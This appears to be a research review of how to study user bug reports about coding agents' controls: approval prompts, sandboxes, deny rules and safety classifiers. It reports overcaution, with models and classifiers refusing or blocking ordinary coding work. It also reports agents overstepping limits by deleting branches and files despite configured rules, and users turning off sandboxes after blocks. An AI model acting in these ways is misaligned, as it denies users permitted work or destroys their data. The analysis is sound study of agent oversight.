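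Sampling the flagged and unflagged reports separately works better. Reading 100 of the 135 flagged reports would find about 30 real cases, and reading 200 of the other 865 would find about two. Applying those rates to all 1,000 reports gives 135 × 0.30 + 865 × 0.01, or roughly 49, close to the true number.

Comparisons between groups are riskier than single counts, because a model that misclassifies Codex reports more often than Claude Code reports will create a false difference between the products. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) used 18 models to repeat 37 labeling tasks from published social science and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Even the best models led to a wrong statistical conclusion about 31% of the time. Small changes in model or prompt could reverse a result, so a researcher who tries several and keeps the most interesting outcome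 can produce evidence for almost anything. Using 100 human labels alone avoided false discoveries better than mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels. A study of restrictions should therefore commit to a model and prompt before looking at any comparison, and check the model's labels against a human-labeled sample from each product and period.

Several models may make the same mistakes, so agreement among them can't replace this check. In the teacher study, when all five models assigned a code, people had also assigned it only 63% of the time. A model's stated confidence can help people choose which labels to check, but Liu and colleagues found that its usefulness varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.8 matched human labels in 17% of its least confident cases and 83% of its most confident ones, while Gemini 3.5 Flash's confidence carried little information over most of its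 range.

### Thirty incidents reconstructed in detail

Yan read issues closely rather than counting large numbers of them, to find out what users had relied on when they let an agent act and where that reliance went wrong. An initial search of the Claude Code and Codex trackers produced 137 candidates, of which Yan read 16. A broader search added Gemini CLI and returned 1,161 issues, including those 16. A script ranked them by signs of a consequential action, a stated expectation, and an attempt to intervene or recover, and Yan read the 90 highest-ranked issues not already read. Of these 106 issues, Yan included 28, which yielded 30 episodes because one thread contained three people's accounts. Fourteen episodes concern Claude Code, twelve Codex and four Gemini CLI.

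To qualify, a report needed an identifiable goal, an expectation about control, an action or change of control state with real consequences, and either a crossed boundary or a failed attempt to intervene or recover. The study excluded generic feature requests, so it provides little evidence about requests to loosen a restriction.

Yan sorted the episodes by the gap between the boundary the user relied on and the enforcement that public evidence could confirm. The table combines this classification with the grades of evidence for the episodes on Yan's list.

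| Gap | Episodes | Reporter only | Reproduced | Confirmed in code | Confirmed by maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear enforcement | 17 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Unseen capability | 5 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Instruction taken for an enforced rule | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Broken control | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 12 | 14 | 3 | 1 |

In cases of unclear enforcement, the control existed and worked as built, but the user could not see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project subfolder, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened files with one tool, but the agent edited through the shell. A corrupted file reached the user's backups before anyone noticed. An unseen capability is something the user did not know the product could do. For example, a product placed a sign-in email address in the model's context, and the address ended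 up in ten commits.

In one of the five instruction cases, a Gemini CLI user asked to see a list of old files before any deletion and lost thousands of current notes. A commenter pointed out that the unpunctuated request was easy to misread. All five cases rest on the reporter's word alone, probably because a model may follow an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, which makes the failure hard to reproduce. Broken controls were rare. In one case, a schedule limited to 17 runs started 116, by the user's count.

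Many of these episodes involve unclear enforcement, so if a codebook offered only "bug" and "user error", coders would have to put more than half of the episodes in a category that doesn't fit.

Yan also coded at which of six stages the boundary failed. Yan added this field after coding 15 episodes and finding that the type of gap did not show where a repair would have to go, then recoded the earlier episodes to include it.

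| Stage | What happens there | Episodes | Types of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The model receives written rules | 4 | 2 unclear, 2 instruction |
| Permission | The harness applies rules and approvals | 5 | 3 unclear, 1 unseen, 1 broken |
| Interface | The screen or tool output informs the user and agent | 5 | 2 unclear, 3 unseen |
| Executor | A command runs | 6 | 3 unclear, 3 instruction |
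| Saved state | Snapshots or schedules change conditions later | 5 | 2 unclear, 1 unseen, 2 broken |
| Recovery | The user resumes or restores earlier work | 5 | 5 unclear |

No user reported noticing the problem before the action began, partly because a report of a dangerous command denied in time would rarely meet the inclusion rule. In 16 episodes, the user noticed only after damage had occurred.

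### One report through every coding decision

In the clearest example of a broken control, a Gemini CLI user wrote deny rules to prevent the agent from ever deleting a Git branch, a separate line of work in a project's version history. The program listed 14 of the rules as active, but the agent then deleted a local branch twice.

The report passed screening because it contained the four required elements: a goal (preventing dangerous commands), an expectation (the deny rules would hold), a consequential action (the deletion) and a crossed boundary. Yan then read the full thread and coded the expectation as based on a control the user had configured. The expectation was reasonable, since Google documents deny rules as a way to refuse matching tool calls.

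The gap was a broken control because the user had understood the control correctly and the program showed it as active. If the documentation had limited deny rules to other kinds of action, the same deletion would have been a case of unclear enforcement. Yan coded the stage as permission because the rules should have stopped the command at that stage.

Yan graded the evidence for this case as "reproduced". A contributor to the project had repeated the failure, and the project's triage bot described it in similar terms, but Yan did not find the defect in the source code and so did not use the higher grade.

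Finally, Yan rated severity in two ways. The first rating described the action without its outcome and judged what it could have led to, so that a lucky ending would not make it look harmless. Deleting a branch can destroy work that exists nowhere else, so Yan gave it the second-highest of four levels, which also covers credentials, external services and pushes to shared repositories. Yan then rated the actual harm as material local damage, although the branch could be restored from a remote copy.

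A second coder might have rated the deletion one level lower, as a significant local change, and the harm as minor. Coders are less likely to disagree about the type of gap, because it depends on facts that anyone can check in the thread.

### Authorized actions that the agent could not take

In three episodes the user had clearly authorized an action and the product blocked it anyway. Two involved Codex's desktop app. The users had chosen full access and told the app never to ask for approval, but it refused to delete cache folders and single files that they had checked in advance. The only explanation it gave was "blocked by policy". Because approvals were off, the users had no way to approve the deletion. One reporter reverse-engineered the app and found that a hidden saved setting overrode the visible one.

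In the other episode, a user had agreed to let the agent delegate a review. The product rejected the delegation because the consent arrived through another task's output instead of directly from the user.

Yan attributes these blocks, like many of the harmful actions, to the user being unable to see which control determined whether an action was allowed. A coder using the codebook above would have to enter "unknown" for the restriction until someone found the hidden setting. A command that fails to run often has no dramatic consequence, so many reports of blocked work would have failed the inclusion rule or ranked too low to be read. Three cases out of 30 are therefore not evidence that blocked work is rare.

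### How far the thirty episodes can be trusted

Yan worked alone. He or she planned to recode about a fifth of the episodes after a delay to test consistency but never did, so the study has no measure of reliability. An AI assistant proposed codes and drafted case notes, though Yan made each final decision. Yan did not record why the first 16 issues seemed worth reading, and 56 of the 90 later summaries cut off part of the thread.

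Yan used a purposive sample, selecting cases for how much they could reveal, so the finding that 17 of the 30 episodes involved unclear enforcement doesn't show that 57% of all control failures are of this type. The episodes also aren't independent, since the 30 share 24 underlying technical problems. The three batches of 30 issues added four, four and five new problems, so further reading would probably have found more. Yan presents the work as a complement to larger studies, such as Al Hasan and Biswas's classification of safety failures.

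The paper also misidentifies one of the open-source products, which affects the evidence grades. It correctly says that two of the three products are open source, but its methods section names Claude Code and Codex instead of Codex and Gemini CLI, which both have the Apache 2.0 license, according to a comparison by codenote. All four episodes confirmed by code or a maintainer concern Codex, and no Claude Code episode was graded above "reproduced". A lower grade for Claude Code may show only that outsiders had less to inspect, and a study that kept only the best-confirmed reports would exclude Claude Code entirely.

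### Usernames, quotations and secrets

Few people who file a bug report expect to appear in a research dataset. Their posts may contain real names, folder paths that reveal an employer, and sometimes passwords or access keys in a pasted log. Even when the posts are public, there is still a risk, because a dataset can bring scattered details together and draw attention to one person's mistake.

Yan replaced usernames with codes, removed paths and secret values, paraphrased identifying quotations and kept the downloaded threads private. The paper still lists each issue's number so that others can check Yan's classifications. Yan does not call the data anonymous because anyone can use that number to find the original post and its author. Yan had no access to an ethics board and judged the study minimal-risk.

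Linking to a report lets readers check a claim but can identify the user who wrote it, and how much a study should disclose depends on the claim. For a count of 2,000 complaints, a study can publish the codebook and totals and give issue numbers only to researchers who ask. For a claim about how one control failed, readers need a link to verify it. To protect a user's privacy, a study has to paraphrase the report as well as omit the link, because a search engine can find an exact sentence in seconds.

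The researcher should scan the downloaded text for keys and passwords before coding starts, and delete them before storing the text or sending it to a model provider. If a key may still work, the researcher should tell its owner privately and never test it. The provider's terms also matter. Liu and colleagues removed personal information and used accounts whose contracts ruled out training on the data.

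In Yan's collection, users had drafted two reports with AI assistance, and an agent had written one. Yan used these as evidence of what happened but not of what the user had been thinking. A codebook should record any disclosure that AI helped write a report, because an agent may have supplied the account of what the user expected and why.

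## Reports about approval prompts and sandboxes

Yan's 30 episodes show in detail how particular controls went wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected almost ten times as many reports to find out why coding agents damage or leak files. The causes they identified include limits that were too weak, too strict or switched off by users.

### The 290 reports of file misuse

The reports run from February 2024 to March 2026. Zhong and colleagues took 205 from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws. Claude Code accounts for 97 of the reports, Codex for 61, Cursor for 37, Gemini for 32, GitHub Copilot for 28, and eight other harnesses for the remaining 35. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

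They class 158 reports as incidents, with confirmed harm, and 49 as exploits, in which someone demonstrated an attack. The other 83 are weaknesses, flaws with no demonstrated impact. In the incidents and exploits, agents overwrote files (44%), deleted them (39%) or leaked secrets (17%). Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% involved some permanent loss.

The researchers read 100 reports by hand and defined categories of impact and cause. An agent then labeled all 290, including the first 100 as a check, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. The paper gives no kappa or other measure of agreement, so readers can't easily tell how consistently a category such as "rigid policy" was applied. It lists every report with a link and a one-line description, so anyone can recount them.

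The reports on the list are also bunched in time. Of the 97 Claude Code reports, 49 have issue numbers between 32,476 and 35,183. At the March 2026 rate of about 2,000 new issues a week, those 49 probably date from nine or ten days of a two-year study.

Zhong and colleagues divide the causes among the model, the harness and the user. One report can have several causes, so the counts add up to more than 290.

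| Role | Reports | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection, in which the agent obeys text planted by an attacker (21) |
| Harness | 218 | Failed guardrail (147); rigid policy (130) |
| User | 105 | Approvals switched off (80); uninformative prompt (31) |

### What the counts say about restrictions

The 130 reports of rigid policy include any fixed policy that did not suit the task, whether it was too strict or so permissive that it let agents damage files anywhere in the project. The 41 reports of "sandbox misfit", a type of failed guardrail, also include both problems. Some of those sandboxes blocked a test suite, and others let the agent delete files inside the permitted area. The paper does not give separate counts for restrictions that were too strict and those that were too loose in either category.

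Judging by their one-line descriptions, roughly 50 of the 290 reports concern a restriction that blocked or interrupted work the user wanted. About two-thirds of those concern Codex, which supplied only a fifth of all reports. One likely reason is that Codex runs its sandbox by default, while Claude Code users have to turn theirs on. Windows is probably another factor, since nearly half of these Codex descriptions mention it.

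Approvals were switched off in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), but this is not the share of users who switch approvals off. The collection covers only misuse, and someone who works without approvals and loses nothing has nothing to report. Suppose 100,000 people use these agents. If 10,000 of them have approvals off and file 80 reports while the other 90,000 file 210, the first group reports misuse more than three times as often. If 50,000 have approvals off, the same counts mean that they report it less than half as often as everyone else. Nothing in the collection distinguishes these cases. Some of the reports also come from security researchers testing a product rather than from ordinary users.

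### Three diagnoses and their remedies

A complaint about a restriction can mean that the restriction is faulty, too broad or wrong in principle. A faulty restriction does not work as its developer intended and needs repair. One that is too broad guards against a real danger but also restricts harmless actions, so the developer should narrow it. A restriction is wrong in principle if it could not serve its purpose even if it worked exactly as designed, and the developer has to replace it. The table applies these diagnoses to reports from Zhong and colleagues' list.

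| Report | Diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's VS Code extension adds a change of folder to the start of every command, so saved approvals no longer match | Faulty | Match the command that the user approved |
| Claude Code's sandbox exempts a command but not the SSH process it starts, so `git push` fails | Faulty | Extend the exemption to that process |
| Codex's Windows sandbox answers every command with an access error | Faulty | Repair the sandbox |
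| Codex's macOS sandbox blocks the test runners Vitest and Jest | Too broad | Allow the operations that the runners need |
| Codex's sandbox blocks access to the graphics processor | Too broad | Let users permit the device |
| A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` gives no sign of what the script will do | Wrong in principle | Control what the script can change |

Diagnosing a reported problem often depends on details the user could not see. Two people can write the same complaint about repeated prompts when one ran into a bug and the other ran into a deliberate time limit.

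### Approvals that do not last

In eleven of the 290 reports, the harness prompted again for something the user had already approved or put on an allowlist. In another six, it kept prompting in a mode that should have ended the prompts. One of the six is *Codex VSCode Extension*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Its author had given Codex full access but still had to approve every change without being able to see it first. Others described 20 or more approvals per request. One user asked a simple question in chat mode, where Codex was not supposed to edit anything, and had to approve 23 commands that only read files.

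Most of these cases look like faults. A harness stores a description of each approved command and compares later commands with it, so a small mismatch is enough to bring the prompt back. Codex on Windows showed the user one command but ran it wrapped in another, and the saved approval did not match. Such faults can also return after a repair. In *VS Code OpenAI Codex keeps asking permission*, a user wrote that the button for approving a whole session had failed, worked again for a while, and then failed again. A count of open issues on a single day would not show this history.

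Some approvals expire by design. Anthropic documents that "don't ask again" lasts permanently for a shell command in a given project, but only until the end of the session for file edits. A user who has to approve edits again in a new session may have a fair complaint, but it is a request for longer-lasting approval rather than a bug report.

Aident's *Codex Keeps Asking for Approval?*, a guide on a software vendor's blog, describes a Codex complaint from August 2026. The user approves a command for the session, moves to another folder and gets the prompt again, because Codex stores the folder as part of the approval. This is sensible for a command that deletes files, since its effect depends on where it runs, but too restrictive for one that prints the date.

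Remembering approvals well would be hard even in a harness without bugs, because agents rarely write the same command twice. Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file. It wrote a short script that checked whether the file existed, made the edit and searched for the result. It then offered to stop asking about any command beginning with `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Accepting would allow in-place edits to any file, while an approval of the exact script would probably never apply again. Users must therefore choose between approving too much and answering more prompts.

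### Prompts that do not show what will happen

The 31 reports of uninformative prompts include both faults and design problems. *Approval only showing start of command* comes from a user who kept private data on a laptop and had set Codex to ask before it exceeded its limits. The prompts seemed strangely simple because Codex displayed only the first of two commands joined by `&&`, so the user was approving the second without seeing it. Repairing the display would fix this fault.

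A shorter or clearer prompt would not help with the setup script in the table above. The existing prompt is accurate and complete, but the user would have to open and understand the script to know what the approval allows. Asking more often makes users less likely to look. Of all the complaints about prompts, this one best supports the view that approving commands one at a time is the wrong control.

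### Sandboxes that stop tests and builds

OpenAI explains in its documentation that Git, package managers and test runners inherit the sandbox's limits when Codex starts them. These tools were not designed for those limits, and they may need access to something that looks unrelated to the task. In *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, a developer found that the compiler for the Mojo programming language crashed because it could not read the size of the processor's cache. The limit was too broad, since reading that number poses no obvious danger. Two extra entries in the sandbox's rules would have allowed it, but the developer found no way to add them in Codex.

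Zhong and colleagues list a similar case in Codex's review mode, where the sandbox blocks all writes. Git failed on macOS because an Apple developer tool needed to write temporary files. It makes sense to block changes to the project during a review, but blocking temporary files doesn't help prevent them.

A closed network is harder to handle, because the restriction that makes a test fail also stops malicious code from sending out private files. The user can make an exception for the particular address, but each exception takes some effort, which is why Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance". A coder reading such a report should record what the command needed, because "Sandbox blocked my tests" could refer to a harmless hardware query or to open access to the internet.

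### Sandbox faults on Windows

Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen, an OpenAI engineer who worked on the later sandbox, writes that users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. The prompts covered too many commands because the harness had no boundary within which commands could run safely.

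The existing Windows isolation tools did not suit a coding agent. AppContainer is meant for apps whose needs are known in advance, and a coding agent's needs are not. Windows Sandbox starts a disposable virtual computer, separate from the user's real project, and Home editions of Windows lack it. OpenAI's first prototype gave sandboxed commands an extra identity and used Windows file permissions to limit where that identity could write. Its network block was advisory, so programs that made their own connections could bypass it. The current design runs commands under special user accounts, and the Windows firewall blocks internet access for one of them. Installing it requires administrator rights.

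Both designs change permissions on the user's real folders, so many things can go wrong. Zhong and colleagues list eight Codex reports of Windows sandbox faults. In one, the setup failed across six versions of the program. In another, the sandbox set the wrong permissions on a new folder, so the agent could write to it only once. In a third, the sandbox left behind entries that denied access, and the user had to remove them by hand. In a fourth, the sandbox failed because Windows had translated the names of its user groups. A ninth report is about Claude Cowork, whose sandbox would not start.

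All nine are faults in which the sandbox blocked things that its policy already allowed, so a more permissive policy would not have helped these users. Counting them as "complaints that sandboxes are too strict" would point the developer toward the wrong remedy.

### From friction to switched-off protection

Zhong and colleagues argue that when a sandbox blocks legitimate work, the harness asks permission to rerun the command outside it, and the repeated prompts lead users to disable the sandbox. They also argue that too many prompts of any kind lead users to approve everything automatically. If they are right, a stricter restriction can leave people less protected. The evidence is much better for some of these steps than for others.

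It is well documented that sandboxes can lead to more approval prompts. In the researchers' own tests, Codex often ran a command in the sandbox, and when the command failed, it asked the user for approval and ran it again. Codex averaged 1.8 tool calls per task, compared with 1.0 for Claude Code. Two Codex reports describe extra prompts after the sandbox failed to handle a folder that was a link to another location.

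The evidence that repeated prompts lead users to switch protection off is weaker. In eight of the 290 descriptions, a restriction pushed or forced users to disable a protection. In seven of these, users turned off a sandbox because it failed or blocked something, with no mention of repeated prompts. Prompts are the reason only in the eighth, in which Claude Code ignored saved approvals. The descriptions are the researchers' summaries, and "forced" may reflect the reporter's frustration more than a lack of alternatives. Still, they suggest that sandbox problems can lead users to disable protection directly, without the repeated prompts that Zhong and colleagues emphasize. If this is common, repairing sandboxes would keep more people protected than reducing prompts.

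The forum thread about Codex's VS Code extension shows how hard it is to infer the order of events. One user replied that they simply chose full access, apparently giving up protection because of the prompts. But the person who started the thread had chosen full access before seeing these prompts, so that Codex could finish a task without interruption. Other users kept their protection. The most-liked proposed fix was to tell Codex to use its file-editing tool instead of shell commands, and another user went back to an older version of the extension.

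Surveys can reach people who never file a report. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. One interviewee sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions, and complained that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

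These answers suggest that people tire of prompts, but not that tired users usually disable protections. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 22.4% refused to give blanket permission. Respondents described their own habits at one point in time, and the researchers recruited them partly through professional contacts and online communities. Salerno and colleagues cite a 93% approval rate for Claude Code, which could reflect tired users, mostly harmless requests, or both. Three interviewees also paid less attention to prompts because a sandbox contained the agent, rather than because the prompts annoyed them.

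Many of the 80 reports show the last step, from disabled protection to damage, but few say why the user had turned approvals off. Zhong and colleagues attribute this choice to the hundreds of prompts per session that users would otherwise have to answer. They connect it to psychological research on decision fatigue but do not count how many of the 80 users gave that reason. The case of the Cursor user who disabled delete protection and lost most of a project comes closest to showing every step, but that user turned the protection off because of a single blocked task and did not mention repeated prompts.

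None of the descriptions covers the whole sequence from friction to damage, though some of the full threads may. Damage can also occur when nobody has disabled the prompts or the sandbox. One Claude Code user approved a series of deletions without reading the prompts, and Codex on Windows deleted documents after running into access errors in its own sandbox.

### Requests to loosen restrictions, and the replies

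Seven of the 290 descriptions mention an explicit request for a change. Three users or groups wanted looser controls, and four wanted tighter ones or clearer warnings. A collection of misuse reports will undercount requests to loosen controls, so the ratio means little. None of the three who wanted looser controls asked for unrestricted access. One asked for automatic approval with a limit on time, task or number of steps. Another asked for an allowlist of safe commands such as tests and builds, and the third asked for settings between the default, which they found too strict, and full access, which they found too permissive.

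Cursor's forum has similar proposals. *Granular approval options for terminal commands and MCP tool calls* proposed approvals that last for a session, a project or all projects. (MCP is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools.) In *Temporary command permission*, a user suggested approvals that expire after an hour or a day, can be withdrawn at any time, and never apply to high-risk commands. Cursor's staff praised this second proposal and passed it to the team.

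*"Always run" permission ignored for terminal commands* reports that Antigravity, Google's coding program, kept asking for permission after the user had chosen "Always run". Because approvals did not last, another Antigravity user went beyond reporting the bug in *Any horizon for the always run/always accept bug fix?* and asked for one button that overrides every prompt, with finer choices to follow later.

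Maintainers sometimes accept a complaint but disagree that it describes a bug. In *Worktree commands cannot be safely whitelisted*, a user objected to repeated approval prompts when Cursor created worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project. Cursor wrote a new script with a unique identifier each time, so no allowlist entry could match it. Cursor staff replied that the behavior was intended and that the post was a feature request. They also said that Cursor planned to move the task out of the shell, which should remove the prompts, but gave no timeline.

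OpenAI responded with changes to Codex's code, each of which removed one source of repeated approval prompts but left others in place. In November 2025, *whitelist command prefix integration in core and tui (#7033)* let users approve a command and save its opening words as a rule. Codex did not offer this option for commands with several parts, which agents often write. A December change, preserved in a copy of the Codex repository called *Agent IDE*, offered the same choice after a sandbox had blocked a command. A January 2026 change, also in *Agent IDE*, made Codex remember, within a session, which files a user had approved for editing.

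Anthropic went further with automatic review, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) presented as a way to leave large tasks running.

Some users object when an agent asks for approval less often. Vaughan reports that OpenAI retired the Codex mode that asked before every change and replaced it with one that asks only when the agent needs to go beyond the sandbox. Teams that used the old prompts to review each edit now have to write their own rules. In *Codex Auto-Editing Files Without Permission in VS Code*, a user complained that Codex had stopped asking before it edited files, and called this unsafe. Developers who measure success by a fall in complaints about prompts may not notice that they have caused new complaints about missing prompts.

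For each request, a researcher should record the maintainer's first reply separately from the eventual outcome. A reply such as "Passed to the team" doesn't mean the product changed, and a developer may ship a change without answering the user who asked for it.

### Staging changes instead of asking first

Zhong and colleagues conclude that harnesses prompt users about the wrong thing at the wrong time. Their remedy is YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the user's real files. When the agent changes or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change in a separate area and leaves the original alone, and the agent continues as if the change were real. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of all the changes and decides whether to keep them.

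YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected, so the agent can notice a mistake and return to an earlier state. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and undid the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, but the real files were still intact and the user could have rejected them.

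Undo does not help once an agent has read a password, so YoloFS asks the user before it allows access to sensitive places. The prompt names the file and the operation instead of the command. If a malicious package tries to read the user's SSH key during a build, the user sees a request to read that key. The answer can become a rule for the file or its folder that applies whatever command the agent uses next. This addresses both opaque commands and approvals that fail to match.

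The researchers measured the effect on prompts by giving agents 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. Some of the files were outside the project or accessible only through a link.

| Setup | Tasks completed | Prompts per task | Inside the project | Outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
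| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

YoloFS cut Claude Code's prompts by more than half without reducing its success. Codex needed equally few prompts with its ordinary sandbox, so YoloFS's advantage over Codex is the ability to inspect and undo changes. The Claude Code baseline also dates from before auto mode became the default.

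The count leaves out the review at the end, because the agent can finish its work without it. About 70% of the tasks change files. One review for each of these tasks would raise the YoloFS average to about 1.1 decisions per task, slightly more than Claude Code alone. Real sessions contain many operations, and a single review would cover them all, so it would add far fewer decisions per operation. But a long list of changes is harder to check, and the tests did not measure whether people would read it.

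In the 112 tasks, a program rather than a person answered every prompt with "allow" and chose "don't ask again" wherever it could. The results therefore measure how often each harness prompts a user who always agrees, but not whether users pay more attention to the remaining prompts or leave the protection on for longer. YoloFS would not have helped most of the users in the sandbox complaints, because it does not control network access or the graphics processor, cannot take back anything the agent has sent to another computer, and does not run on Windows.

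## Reports about refusals and safety classifiers

Users can turn off most approval prompts and sandboxes, but not a provider's safety classifier. When the classifier stops their work, they get a short message, and much of what they write about the cause is guesswork.

### What a blocked user sees

In April 2026 a Cursor user switched a software project from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released. The project had run on Opus 4.6 for weeks without trouble, but on Opus 4.7 every action failed with a message that the request was "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy". Others soon reported similar blocks in the thread, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*. One was writing a web calculator. Another, whose project scheduled work on an industrial assembly line, changed models after the filter blocked the message "hello!".

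Cursor's staff replied that the filter belongs to Anthropic and checks the full conversation and the codebase. A file that the agent read earlier may therefore cause a block, rather than the message the user has just typed. In *Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) Usage Policy Violations*, a user asked the model to repair files saved with the wrong character encoding. The model found more than 160 and was blocked as it began to fix them. The user could not see how this violated any policy. The error message cites Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers every use of the company's products, but does not specify which rule applied.

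Claude Code now reroutes some requests instead of blocking them, as Cornelißen (2026) describes in *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*. When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable or Opus 5.5 as cybersecurity-related, Claude Code reruns it on the older Opus 4.8 and stays on that model until the user switches back. A user who doesn't notice the change may later complain that the model has become worse, and a search for "blocked" will not find that complaint.

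Some refusals have nothing to do with a classifier. *Claude Code Opus 4.7 keeps checking on malware*, a Hacker News post, describes repeatedly seeing lines such as "Own bug file — not malware" at the start of tasks. The model also once refused to work on an HTML parser because it mistook the work for an attempt to bypass security measures. The personal blog rentierdigital suggests that such behavior may have arisen because Claude Code added an instruction, hidden from users, each time the agent read a file. In a tracker report discussed there, someone gave five subagents (helper agents that work in parallel) the same prompt, and three refused while two finished the work. The blog calls such refusals the dominant theme of issues filed since Opus 4.7, which is hard to believe given how busy the tracker is.

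The table lists the causes that users have run into and that a coder needs to separate.

| Cause | What the user sees | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks the request | An error that cites the usage policy | "hello!" in a scheduling project |
| A classifier reroutes the request | The session continues on an older model | Analysis of compiled programs in Claude Code |
| The harness adds an instruction | The model declines in its own words | Three of five subagents refuse the same task |
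| Training limits a skill | Weaker answers, with no notice | Some AI research skills in Claude Fable 5.2 |
| The provider restricts the account | A warning or a closed account | Codex users who took their own devices apart |

### Limits that users cannot see

Restrictions that users can't see are the hardest to report. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a safeguard that would detect requests about developing frontier language models and make the answers less effective without telling the user. Affected users would have seen only a poor answer. The policy became known because Anthropic had described it in the model's system card, a technical document published with the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported the company's retreat one day after the model became public. According to Willison, in *Anthropic Walks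 Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, Anthropic apologized and said that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

Users who know that a provider once secretly weakened answers have reason to suspect it of doing so again. In November, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models try to sabotage machine learning research "at every stage" (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research while the model is in use, but that it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. Neither a user who gets bad code nor someone reading that user's complaint can tell whether the cause was such a limit or an ordinary mistake.

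### False positive or intended limit

Telling a false positive from an intended limit requires knowing what triggered the classifier and what its developer meant it to block. The provider can know both, but the user knows only what the project is for, and readers of the post have to take the user's word for that.

A safety classifier can flag a harmless request and still be working as intended. Penetration tests are authorized attempts to break into a system, and capture-the-flag exercises are puzzles that teach the same skills. Cornelißen quotes a passage of Claude Code's documentation in which Anthropic warns that both often trigger the switch to Opus 4.8 on the first request, and calls this "expected routing". A student whose exercise is rerouted can fairly complain of blocked work, but the classifier did what Anthropic intended. It's hard to imagine, though, that anyone meant to block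 the greeting in the scheduling project.

Users in the main Cursor thread proposed several incompatible theories about one error message. Some blamed a bug in Anthropic's filter. Another thought the problem was how Cursor handles the agent's questions, and another wondered whether Anthropic was trying to push people from Cursor to its own products. One user decided the block was right but badly explained. Their project analyzes surveillance footage, and part of it could look like an attempt to add bias to a system.

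Staff replies do not always explain why a request was blocked. In *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a user wrote that it was not at all clear what in the request had caused the warning, and the reply was "I imagine it's a false positive". A coder who classified that report as a confirmed false positive would be recording a guess. For most reports of this type, the accurate entry under "operation" is "unknown".

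### The rise in complaints in April 2026

The Register, a technology news site, counted complaints about usage-policy blocks in the Claude Code tracker. According to SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, the complaints had increased sharply since October 2025, with more than 30 in April 2026. Users described refusals of prompts in Russian and blocks on teaching material for a cybersecurity lab. SC Media does not report which search terms The Register used or how it counted duplicates.

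The tracker was also growing, and issue numbers give a rough estimate of how fast. Zhang and colleagues' dataset, which ends in mid-December 2025, contains 14,804 Claude Code issues, and azkore counted 32,769 by March 14. The report about the five subagents is number 49,363 and dates from around the release of Opus 4.7, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) covered on April 16. A complaint from October 30 is number 106,167. GitHub numbers proposed code changes in the same series as issues, so estimates based on these last two numbers are upper limits.

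| Period | Increase | Days | New issues per 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-December to mid-March | 17,965 | 92 | About 5,900 |
| Mid-March to mid-April | At most 16,594 | 33 | At most 15,100 |
| Mid-April to end of October | At most 56,804 | 197 | At most 8,700 |

April 2026 falls partly in each of the last two periods. If the tracker received between 8,700 and 15,100 issues that month, 30 complaints were about 0.2% to 0.35% of them. That is close to the 0.4% of bugs that Zhang and colleagues attribute to content filtering, although their figure covers three products and only closed, labeled bugs.

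At the winter volume, the same share would have meant 12 to 20 complaints a month. If there were fewer, the share rose as well as the count. For example, if the tracker received six a month that winter, the count would have grown fivefold by April, but the share only two to three and a half times. The growth of the tracker would then explain a good part of the increase, but not all of it.

Claude's users had other reasons to be annoyed that month. Axios reported weeks of complaints that Opus 4.6 had quietly become worse. Anthropic later traced such complaints to three faults, including a March 4 change that reduced how much the model reasoned by default, and had fixed all three by April 20. These faults would not produce error messages about the usage policy, but dissatisfied users may be quicker to report such messages. Counts for the weeks just before and after April 16 would separate the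 effect of the new model from general dissatisfaction better than monthly totals do.

### The same complaint on Cursor's forum

Cursor's forum allows a comparison because its users ran the same model in a different harness. Staff there wrote that the cyber safeguards in Opus 4.7 were stricter than those in 4.6, so a project or prompt that used to work could now fail. They gave the same explanation in *Request blocked by Anthropic*.

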